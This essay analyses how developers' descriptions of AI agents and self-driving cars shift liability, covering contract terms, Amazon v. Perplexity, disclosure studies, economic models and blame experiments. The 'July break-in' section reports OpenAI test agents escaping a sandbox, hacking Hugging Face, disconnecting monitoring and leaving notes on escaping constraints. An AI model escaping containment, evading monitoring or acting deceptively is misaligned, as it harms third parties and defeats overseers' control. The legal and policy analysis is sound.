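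OpenAI has advertised how long its agents can keep working, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its *Business Terms* make the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under your account". ConductAtlas quotes another OpenAI clause, under which users are "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". On 30 September 2026 OpenAI added duties for people who use its autonomous agents, called Dots. According to ConductAtlas, users must give the agents clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and are liable for the agents' transactions.

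Anthropic and OpenAI openly tell users that their agents take actions, so these terms do not understate what the software does. Tesla needs its Level 2 label to keep the customer legally the driver, but Anthropic and OpenAI can get a similar result by contract however autonomous their agents are. They therefore have less reason to play down that autonomy to customers.

The user can reasonably bear some of the responsibility. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight knows their own budget and dates, and can set a spending limit more easily than the developer can guess one.

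A user's duty to monitor an agent is harder to defend if the product makes monitoring difficult. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents and found that users of some browser agents cannot easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result, and that four of the 30 had no documented way to stop them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did better because it asks for approval at checkout and offers a mode for watching critical actions live. But people mostly buy an agent so they can do something else while it works, and a user who has to watch every step gains little.

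### What the terms cannot do

Terms that make the user responsible for an AI agent's actions can largely determine how losses are divided between developer and user. If an agent orders the wrong goods, the developer will cite the clause and probably refuse to pay. Some contracts also require the user to reimburse the developer for claims that other people bring. Courts can refuse to enforce terms they consider unfair, especially against consumers, but few people will sue over a wrong order.

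However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person had not accepted the agent developer's terms. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains that tort law lets an injured party seek compensation without a contract.

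The person who lost the place could in principle sue the user, the developer or both. To win against the developer in negligence, they would have to show, among other things, that this type of harm was foreseeable. The developer could not use its terms to block the claim, but it could use them as evidence that it had told the user to supervise the agent. If it lost, it might try to use the terms to recover the money from the user.

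The claim might still fail in practice. Interface points out that tort law often handles purely economic losses badly, and that people harmed by an agent may not know one was involved. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms for what counts as reasonable are still emerging. Anat Lior, a legal scholar, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software, and that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility.

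Interface proposes moving liability from users to developers as the user's control shrinks, as Britain has done for self-driving vehicles. This would match responsibility to control better than today's terms do. It would also give developers a new reason to rate their agents' autonomy as low, unless someone else assigned the rating.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In a court dispute with Amazon, the AI company Perplexity has argued that its agent's actions should be treated as the user's. Amazon had not agreed to treat them that way and did not want the agent using its store.

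In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

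Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026), so Amazon could not easily block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the Assistant.

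In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Perplexity replied that its own computers never entered Amazon's, because Amazon's pages went to the user's browser and Perplexity received only screenshots. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and called it "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's directions. Outside court, it made a similar argument for letting agents ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. Staufer and colleagues quote its claim that AI assistants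 "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for someone.

Amazon argued that a system that navigates an online store on its own is unlike a browser that displays pages. It said Perplexity had admitted that the Assistant proceeds autonomously and "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon wanted the court to treat the Assistant's actions as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them.

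Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. Her ruling meant that a customer's permission was not enough if the website had refused, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August.

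The three appeal judges reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so they had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. They found that on these facts it was the customer. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could escape liability for the Assistant in other kinds of case, including tort claims, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering.

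Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon may still produce better evidence. Amazon can also enforce its terms of service against the customers who send the Assistant.

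### Did Perplexity understate its agent?

The comparison with Safari does seem to understate the Assistant's autonomy. Staufer and colleagues placed Comet at levels 4 to 5 of the five-level scale for agents, the highest in their index, because it proceeds on its own once the user has started it. Filling in a saved address is a much smaller job, and the appeals court observed that the Assistant seemed to do more than collect data passively. But Perplexity mainly argued that the Assistant acts for the user, which can be true even of a very autonomous agent, just as a human assistant who goes shopping alone can still be acting for an employer.

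The Assistant's lack of identification is better evidence of understatement. Without it, the Assistant's visits could pass for an ordinary customer's, so to Amazon they seemed to involve no automation. Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself and how Amazon would use that information.

It is less clear what Perplexity avoided by not identifying its agent. This kept the agent in a shop that would have excluded it, but no court has yet held that Perplexity had a legal duty to identify it. Perplexity also didn't win the appeal by making the Assistant seem simple, because the judges called it a tool "however advanced" it was. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection under the hacking law. Developers will probably try to keep that protection by stressing the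 user's instructions and saying less about their own servers.

### What developers disclose

Other developers besides Perplexity also left their agents unidentified. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default to users or third parties that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six explicitly used browser-like strings that made their traffic resemble a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

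The index covers agents available by the end of 2025 and records 45 pieces of information about each. It assigns autonomy levels based on public documents and demonstrations, using the scale Feng had worked on, so the levels don't depend on a developer's label. Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3. Business platforms rated low while a customer was setting up an agent, but often reached levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running, when an incoming email or database change could trigger it with no person involved.

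A single autonomy level for a product can therefore hide differences in how much human approval it requires. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, the default settings require a person to approve actions, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without approval. A company could truthfully describe the default and leave out how customers use the product.

Developers disclosed much less about safety. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without matching safety results. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it, although planning, tools and memory can make an agent dangerous in ways that tests of the model would miss.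 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing, because the researchers used public sources, ran no experiments, and got substantive comments from only four companies. But customers have the same public sources. Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave guardrails to the customer, who then becomes responsible for a system without seeing how anyone tested it.

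### The July break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face detected it. The agents were working for OpenAI itself, so there was no customer its terms could make responsible.

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it ran them safely. Relying on press reports, they said OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" because monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and an agent had left notes on escaping the company's constraints.

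California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation that began at the time of the break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The attorney general wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and listed the reports and safeguards it had produced since July.

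The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, removed their safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

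The same complaint's statement that the models "do not behave predictably" does not necessarily contradict its claim of foreseeability, because the ordinary negligence rule requires only that a developer could have foreseen the type of harm. OpenAI may have had good reason to expect that some agent would attack someone, even if it had no idea that its agents would attack Hugging Face. The court may frame the question differently because California is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. It has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

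The state also uses OpenAI's openness against it, noting that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is a fair point about foreseeability, but it could lead other developers to say less about what their models can do. Saying less would be a poor defence, because negligence also depends on what a reasonable developer would have known.

### The case against saying that agents decide

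Calling an AI agent "rogue" overstates its independence, and some critics think this is the greater danger. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that words such as "learning", "values" and "trust" bring assumptions about people into the rules for AI agents. Background checks, discipline and chains of accountability all assume someone who persists over time and answers for their choices, and an AI agent is not someone a company can hold accountable in that way.

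Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations could make the model "confused" and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that a statistical description would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as output filters independent of the model. They concede that the limits were defensible anyway, and that they can't show different words would have led to different engineering.

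The argument supports keeping legal responsibility with the people who choose an agent's tools and permissions and decide which safeguards to switch off. Saying "the agent decided to do it" omits their role. California already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

But refusing to say that agents make decisions doesn't settle which people are responsible for what agents do. The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool, which helped Perplexity by making the customer the one who used it. A Comet user may do no more than type a sentence, while Perplexity controls the rest. A business that builds an agent on HubSpot chooses the agent's triggers and permissions but can't inspect the underlying model. If responsibility depends on how much each party configures, the business should bear a larger share than the Comet user, whatever terms either of them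 accepted.

Developers can also report autonomy without psychological words by stating how many steps an agent takes between approvals, which actions need approval, and whether the user can stop it partway. Staufer and colleagues do roughly this, and explain in a footnote that a system "chooses" something only in the sense that it computes.

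## When a lower description pays the developer

Developers do not always gain by understating what their products do. Playing down MCAS helped Boeing sell aircraft, but Tesla would probably have sold fewer cars if it had given customers the description it gave the California DMV. The following calculation uses entirely invented figures to illustrate when a lower description pays.

Suppose each unit of a product causes an average of $100 of harm over its life. If the developer calls the product "supervised", courts and insurers put most of that cost on other people, and the developer pays $20. If it calls the same product "autonomous", it pays $90 for harm and another $15 for tests, permits and reports, or $105 in total. The "supervised" label therefore saves the developer $85 per unit.

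The developer has to weigh this saving against two costs. It loses sales, because customers pay more for a product that works by itself, and it may face penalties if someone proves the label false. If the saving is 85, lost sales are 60 and expected penalties are 5, the lower label leaves the developer 20 better off. If lost sales are 90, the developer loses money even without a penalty.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the first case, it would have to exceed 25 per unit for an honest label to be more profitable. If regulators catch one false label in twenty, the penalty itself would have to exceed 500 per unit, five times the harm the product does. Real penalties can be much smaller than the sums at stake. For example, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies it covers.

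The lost sales depend partly on how well buyers understand the label. Suppose that users bear any harm the developer does not, which is 80 under the lower label, "supervised", and 10 under the higher one. A buyer who knew this would pay 70 less for the "supervised" product for that reason alone. The developer would then lose most of its saving to the lower price and keep only the 15 it saves in compliance costs. Shifting harm is therefore most profitable when buyers underestimate the harm they will bear, or when it falls on bystanders who cannot recover their losses.

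An honest developer whose product really needs supervision would make the same calculation. In that case the lower label is correct and may prevent accidents by prompting people to pay attention. The figures can show a motive for understatement, but showing that a particular developer understated its product takes evidence about the product.

The earlier cases differ mainly in how many sales the company stood to lose by understating what its product could do. Boeing stood to lose none, because airlines wanted an aircraft that needed little new training. Tesla could have lost sales, because its customers were paying for the prospect of a car that drives itself. Companies that sell AI agents can put responsibility on users through their terms, so they would gain less from understating what the agents can do.

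### One description for buyers and another for regulators

A developer that can describe its product differently to different people may avoid having to choose between a higher and a lower description. It can tell buyers that the product is autonomous and keep the 60 in sales, while telling regulators that it needs supervision and saving the 85.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when listeners can learn something from a speaker in this position. The speaker knows which of two situations is true, and two listeners, who do not, must each choose an action to suit it. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk", meaning they are free to make, not binding and impossible to check. The listeners are rational, so they ignore any claim the speaker would make whether or not it was true.

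A private claim is informative only if the speaker would want that listener to know the truth in either situation. In public, the speaker weighs the combined effect on both listeners and may prefer to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a company that wants the highest possible bond rating and the lowest possible wage demands from its union. Neither audience should believe what the company says in private, but it may be credible when it speaks to both at once.

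The table applies the model to a developer, again with invented figures. Each entry is what the developer gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. In this example, a true claim of autonomy earns 90 in sales and a false one only 60, because some customers find out that it is false.

| What the product can really do | Buyers | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
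| Work unsupervised | +90 | −85 | +5 |
| Work only under supervision | −60 | +85 | +25 |

If this developer spoke only to buyers, it would always claim autonomy, so a sensible buyer would learn nothing from the claim. If it spoke only to regulators, it would always say that the product needs supervision. But when both audiences hear the same statement, the developer does better by telling the truth, whether or not the product needs supervision. This result depends on the payoffs, though. If a true claim of autonomy also earned 60, the first total would be −25, and the developer would tell everyone that the product needed supervision.

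Speaking in public can also destroy honesty that existed in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the subject will read it. Similarly, a developer might tell a safety agency about its near misses in confidence but stop if customers could read the reports.

Real audiences are less sceptical than those in the model. The DMV concluded that Tesla's marketing was misleading, which would not matter if every buyer had discounted it. Regulators may doubt a developer's claim but be unable to act, because where the law lets a manufacturer assign its own level, a claim of Level 2 takes effect even if officials do not believe it. Tesla's letters to the DMV became public only because PlainSite requested them, so for a time the company could address regulators and buyers separately.

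The developer may do even better by being vague. Suppose that without a clear statement buyers treat the product as autonomous and regulators leave it alone. On the table's figures, the developer then gains 90 if the product can work unsupervised and 85 if it cannot, compared with 5 and 25 from an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who wants to keep two candidates for one promotion and so prefers to remain inscrutable. A name such as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can similarly be read as describing either an autonomous product or one that needs supervision.

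### Why suspicion does not force disclosure

Economists have a standard reason to expect sellers to reveal the quality of their goods even if no law requires it. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and each seller can prove its grade for free. Buyers assume a seller who offers no proof has the average grade of all who offer none. Sellers with a 10 therefore come forward, which lowers the average among the rest, so sellers with a 9 come forward too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from proof.

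The argument depends on easy and reliable proof, which is often missing for autonomy. For example, no test can settle a feature's SAE level. Silence is also common. Most of the AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no published safety results, so a customer could hardly treat each omission as a sign of bad results.

Also, when a developer stays silent, a suspicious buyer assumes that the product does less than its rivals, while a suspicious regulator should assume that it does more than the developer admits. Proof that satisfies the buyer gives the regulator grounds to act. In the first example, a developer that proved its product's autonomy would gain 60 in sales but lose 85 in liability and compliance, so it would stay silent and accept the buyers' suspicion.

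Buyers may also not care enough to ask. Pedestrians and other drivers do not buy the car, so their suspicion does not affect the developer's sales. Naibel Benavides Leon, for example, had no say in how Tesla described Autopilot.

### The advantage of not knowing

The standard argument also assumes that the seller knows what it is selling. A developer that has never measured how its system behaves has nothing to reveal, and it may have good reasons to stay ignorant.

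*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. More investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If somebody has proved that the product is harmful, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product. Without proof, it can only try to ban the product as a precaution.

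They found that the rules under which a regulator acts most efficiently leave the firm no reason to investigate how harmful its product is. When expected harm is not large, the regulator allows products whose harm nobody has measured, so a firm that measures it only exposes itself to fines. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans unmeasured products. The firm could avoid the ban by proving how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take its whole profit. Lower fines would give the firm a reason to measure harm, but the regulator would make worse decisions.

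Figueroa and colleagues mainly had in mind products that a firm cannot easily change, such as asbestos and tobacco. Software developers can fix many problems after release, so they gain more from looking for them. But the model fits a capability threshold quite well. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and a positive result would have triggered duties that having no test did not. There is no evidence that OpenAI avoided building a test to escape those duties.

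The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about lawsuits in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A company that investigates its product's risks can cite that work as proof of reasonable care. But its records can also help people suing it prove that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, such as those the jury awarded in the Benavides case, on top of compensation.

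The risk of being sued can discourage testing in many industries, and fear of bad publicity would discourage some tests even if nobody could sue. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in frontier AI. Makers of other dangerous products often have to answer to a regulator if they do not test, and he finds advance regulation of AI weak by comparison. SB 53, which he cites, requires a safety framework but lets the developer decide what goes in it. Society also depends unusually heavily on a few AI companies to discover risks, because they have most of the expertise and information.

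Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not fully solve the problem. Claimants would no longer have to show that the developer was careless, but evidence of what it knew would still increase what it owes, because that evidence can bring punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

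He also argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because the claimant has less else to prove. Suppose a developer has to choose between running a model on its own servers, where it can log use, and publishing the model for anyone to download. If criminals use the downloaded version for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. That difficulty gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under either rule. Under negligence, though, a jury might find that release careless, which gives the developer a reason to hold back that strict liability does not provide.

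Lawsuits also uncover evidence. A claimant who has to prove negligence has reason to investigate a company's internal decisions, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private litigants helped start car recalls. Still, he concludes that changing the liability rule cannot remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and that the law also needs duties that apply before any harm occurs.

His argument exposes a weakness in the test for understatement, which depends on whether the developer knew that its description was too low. The less a developer investigates, the harder it is to show that it knew, and a company that chose not to find out can give a low description in good faith.

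### How liability changes the product

The calculation at the start treated the product as fixed and covered only how to describe it. Over time, the division of liability also affects what the developer builds.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer that chooses how autonomous to make a product whose users must sometimes step in. With greater autonomy, users step in less often, but they are less attentive and cause more harm when they do. In the paper's worked example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort, and the manufacturer sets a price low enough for everyone to buy.

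| Autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | Harm if so | Development cost | Total cost to society | Maker's profit if users are liable | Maker's profit if the maker is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High autonomy costs society least, but if users pay for the harm, the maker earns more from the less autonomous version and builds that one. If the maker pays, it earns more from the highly autonomous version. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that makers may underinvest in autonomy when some users do not realise that their attention will lapse, and that more liability for the maker can correct this.

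The correction can slow the product's spread. In the example, a quarter of users are "naive" about their attention and will pay less. A liable maker would earn 2 instead of 1 by raising the price of the highly autonomous version to 42 and selling only to the other three-quarters. By the same arithmetic, it would earn 5.5 by selling those users the less autonomous version at 26, so maker liability does not guarantee greater autonomy. In an extension where all users understand their limits and can choose to concentrate harder, the best rule leaves all liability with them.

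Users in this model can see exactly how autonomous the product is, so the maker cannot understate it. But a developer that can leave users liable for accidents has less reason to build a product that works without them. Its claim of limited autonomy may then be accurate partly because the law rewarded it for limiting the product's autonomy.

Obidzinski and Oytana also assume that only the human causes harm, but in the Tempe crash, Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) allow the AI to cause accidents itself, including rare large-scale disasters. They find that charging developers more than the actual cost of ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even when it reduces research. Whether liability should push autonomy up or down therefore depends a good deal on whether the human or the AI makes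 the mistakes.

Liability can also shift between developer and user while a product is running. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, by Langlais and Li, models a robot with an autonomous mode, in which its designer faces product liability, and a human-driven mode, in which ordinary accident law applies to its user. The Autopilot crashes in which drivers regained control just before impact illustrate how much liability under such a rule depends on when the mode switches.

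In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) consider experts, such as doctors and lawyers, who rely on AI for advice. An expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one, such as surgery, that may harm someone else. She can buy a recommendation from an AI system and pay to check it, though checking catches only some errors. The developer can invest in accuracy, but nobody outside the company can see how much it invests.

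If the expert is liable, she checks the advice and acts on it as carefully as society would want. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy beyond what the technology already provides, because buyers will not pay for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because the developer will pay for a mistake.

The size of the incentive can be calculated from one of their numerical illustrations, in which the risky course goes wrong 30 per cent of the time and causes harm of 20. A completely unreliable system gives random advice, so it misses half of the bad cases. Making it perfectly accurate would save a liable developer 3 per user if users checked nothing, and 0.6 if they caught 80 per cent of the errors. It would save the developer nothing if the users were liable.

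De Chiara and colleagues compare the liability rules by the combined profits of developer and expert. Making the expert liable can yield higher combined profits only if it leads her to check the system's advice. Once the system is accurate enough that checking is not worth the effort, making the developer liable is better, so the best rule may change as the technology improves. A developer that keeps describing a very accurate system as a mere assistant could keep the expert liable after the reason for that rule no longer applies.

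De Chiara and colleagues also examine a compromise in which the expert escapes liability if she checks. This leads to more checking than is worthwhile, some of it done only to shift the blame, much like the token reviews that worry European regulators. In their model, a simpler remedy in principle is to let everyone see how accurate the system is. Buyers would then pay for accuracy, and leaving the expert liable would work well.

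### What experiments show about blame

All this assumes that a lower description moves the cost of accidents to users. That depends partly on how people assign blame, which recent experiments have measured.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies about mistakes at a bank, such as a lending team's discrimination against applicants. Participants imagined a team made up of one person and either an AI system or a second person. They were not told which member had made the mistake. They rated the first person's responsibility from 0 to 100, sometimes imagining themselves as that person.

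| Study | Sample | Whom participants rated | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in all | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in all | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
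| 4 | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI rather than another human, including when they were that human themselves. They saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this perception statistically explained the effect, while beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not.

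The explanation supports the idea that understatement can benefit a developer, since making its system seem less autonomous might shift more blame onto the person working beside it. But Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, not two descriptions of the same AI. They also did not preregister their studies by committing to hypotheses and a method in advance. And they used imagined mistakes with no evidence about who was at fault, whereas a real accident usually leaves some.

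*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised conference submission, comes closer to varying the human's role. Its experiment gave 260 participants a scenario in which an AI triage system wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority and the patient died. Versions of the scenario differed in whether a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once it was running. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

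Responsibility ratings were nearly the same whether the nurse authorised decisions or only watched. Both arrangements differed sharply from the one in which the nurse had no control, with effect sizes above 1.39 for the nurse and above 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. Presumably people find it hard to blame a nurse who could do nothing. Ratings for the AI were effectively the same across the arrangements.

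A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system responded to the reasons that mattered to the people in charge and whether somebody understood its limits. This affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board, but explained only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in them. It did not significantly change the nurse's rating, so evidence that a system was badly designed may lead people to blame others as well without blaming the operator less.

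Operators may see their own position differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with more, while the groups with two, four or six did not differ significantly from one another. The reported statistics imply that the number of options accounted for over a third of the variation in the ranked answers.

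The people with no real choice rated the developer's responsibility much the same as everyone else did, so the responsibility that overseers no longer felt did not pass to the company. These participants also made the best decisions, because the AI always left a correct action available. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could offer a pretend choice to make overseers feel responsible. The option of rejecting every action was probably one such choice, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

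None of these experiments shows that a developer shifts blame to the human by describing a system as less autonomous or capable while everything else stays the same. The experiment with trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one, comes closer to showing that a lower description would reduce the developer's own liability. The triage results suggest that lowering the description slightly would achieve little, because people's judgments depended on whether a human had any role at all, and they barely distinguished a nurse who approved decisions from one who watched.

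### Developers that accept liability

Some developers take on liability that they could have left with their customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against lawsuits claiming that material from its AI software infringed copyright. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to use the software. It also commits Microsoft to work harder at avoiding infringement, because Microsoft will pay if it fails.

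The invented figures show why a safer developer might accept liability when a riskier one would not. Suppose a competitor's product causes expected harm of 30 instead of 100, and courts divide the harm in the same proportions. The competitor would bear 6 under the "supervised" label and 42 under the "autonomous" label, of which 27 is liability and 15 is compliance. The "supervised" label now saves only 36. If it still costs 60 in sales, the competitor is better off calling its product autonomous and accepting the liability. A promise to pay therefore gives buyers better evidence of safety than an advertisement does, because it costs a careless company more than a careful one.

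Accepting liability also suits developers whose products appeal mainly because customers don't have to check them. People buy a Level 3 car so that they can look away while it drives, and few would pay extra for one if the manufacturer blamed them for doing so. A clinic might hesitate to buy software that diagnoses patients without a doctor if its own staff had to answer for diagnoses they had not made. In both cases the developer can limit its promise to the conditions it has tested.

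Microsoft's promise covers one kind of loss. A developer would find it much harder to estimate the cost of covering everything a general-purpose agent might do, which may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI make users responsible for their agents' actions. A broad promise could also make customers careless. De Chiara and colleagues find that an expert with little reputation at stake stops checking altogether when the developer is liable.

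A developer's promise to accept full liability cannot cover damage greater than its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cause one trillion dollars in damage and the other five trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so its promise would give it no reason to choose the safer release.

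## Rules that could correct understated descriptions

Developers gain most from understating a system when they choose its legal category, the category determines their duties, and nobody else holds the records that would show the category is wrong. Lawmakers in Britain, the EU and the United States have changed some of these conditions, mostly for reasons other than stopping understatement.

### Britain: the state assigns the category

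Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary, rather than the manufacturer, makes the final decision on whether a car counts as self-driving. A car passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the car and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene at once. The authorisation states where and when each feature may drive the car.

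Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for keeping the car up to the standard. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. That immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the allotted time runs out. Regulations must make that time long enough for a person to prepare. The car must drive safely until the time ends and cope if nobody responds.

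Last-second handovers like those in the Autopilot crashes would have different legal consequences in an authorised car. A person who took over that late would keep the immunity for what the car had already set in motion, as long as they then drove as a careful and competent driver would. But they would have to prove they were the user-in-charge at the time, and the company would probably have the best records.

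The Act also makes it an offence for the company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned of. Regulations can require the company to nominate a person who is responsible for the information and shares the company's criminal liability. Such a person at Boeing would have had a strong reason to put together what the engineers and the technical pilots each knew about MCAS.

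These offences apply only to companies that hold or want an authorisation or an operator's licence. The Act does not oblige a carmaker that calls its system driver assistance to apply. The test also depends partly on design intent, so a car that could drive itself would fail if its maker had always meant a person to supervise it. A company could therefore still stay outside the scheme by understating its product.

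The UK's marketing rules make understating a car's autonomy less attractive. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless", that sellers may use from 7 January 2027 only for cars the government has authorised or listed as self-driving. Sellers may still apply "autonomous" to a single function such as emergency braking. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a broader offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself.

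A carmaker would then find it much harder to tell regulators that its car needs supervision while telling customers that it does not. In the invented figures used earlier, telling them different things let the company keep both the $60 in sales and the $85 saving. Under the British rules it has to give up one of them. If the saving is larger, the company will still say that the car needs supervision, but it will say so to everybody.

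Under the broader offence, courts must assume that an unauthorised car cannot drive itself safely, so a company that truthfully advertised that its car could do so might commit a crime. The rule has a good purpose, since authorisation would mean little if manufacturers could certify their own cars in advertisements. But it enforces modest descriptions even when they are inaccurate, so buyers will not learn from the marketing that a car can do more than its category suggests.

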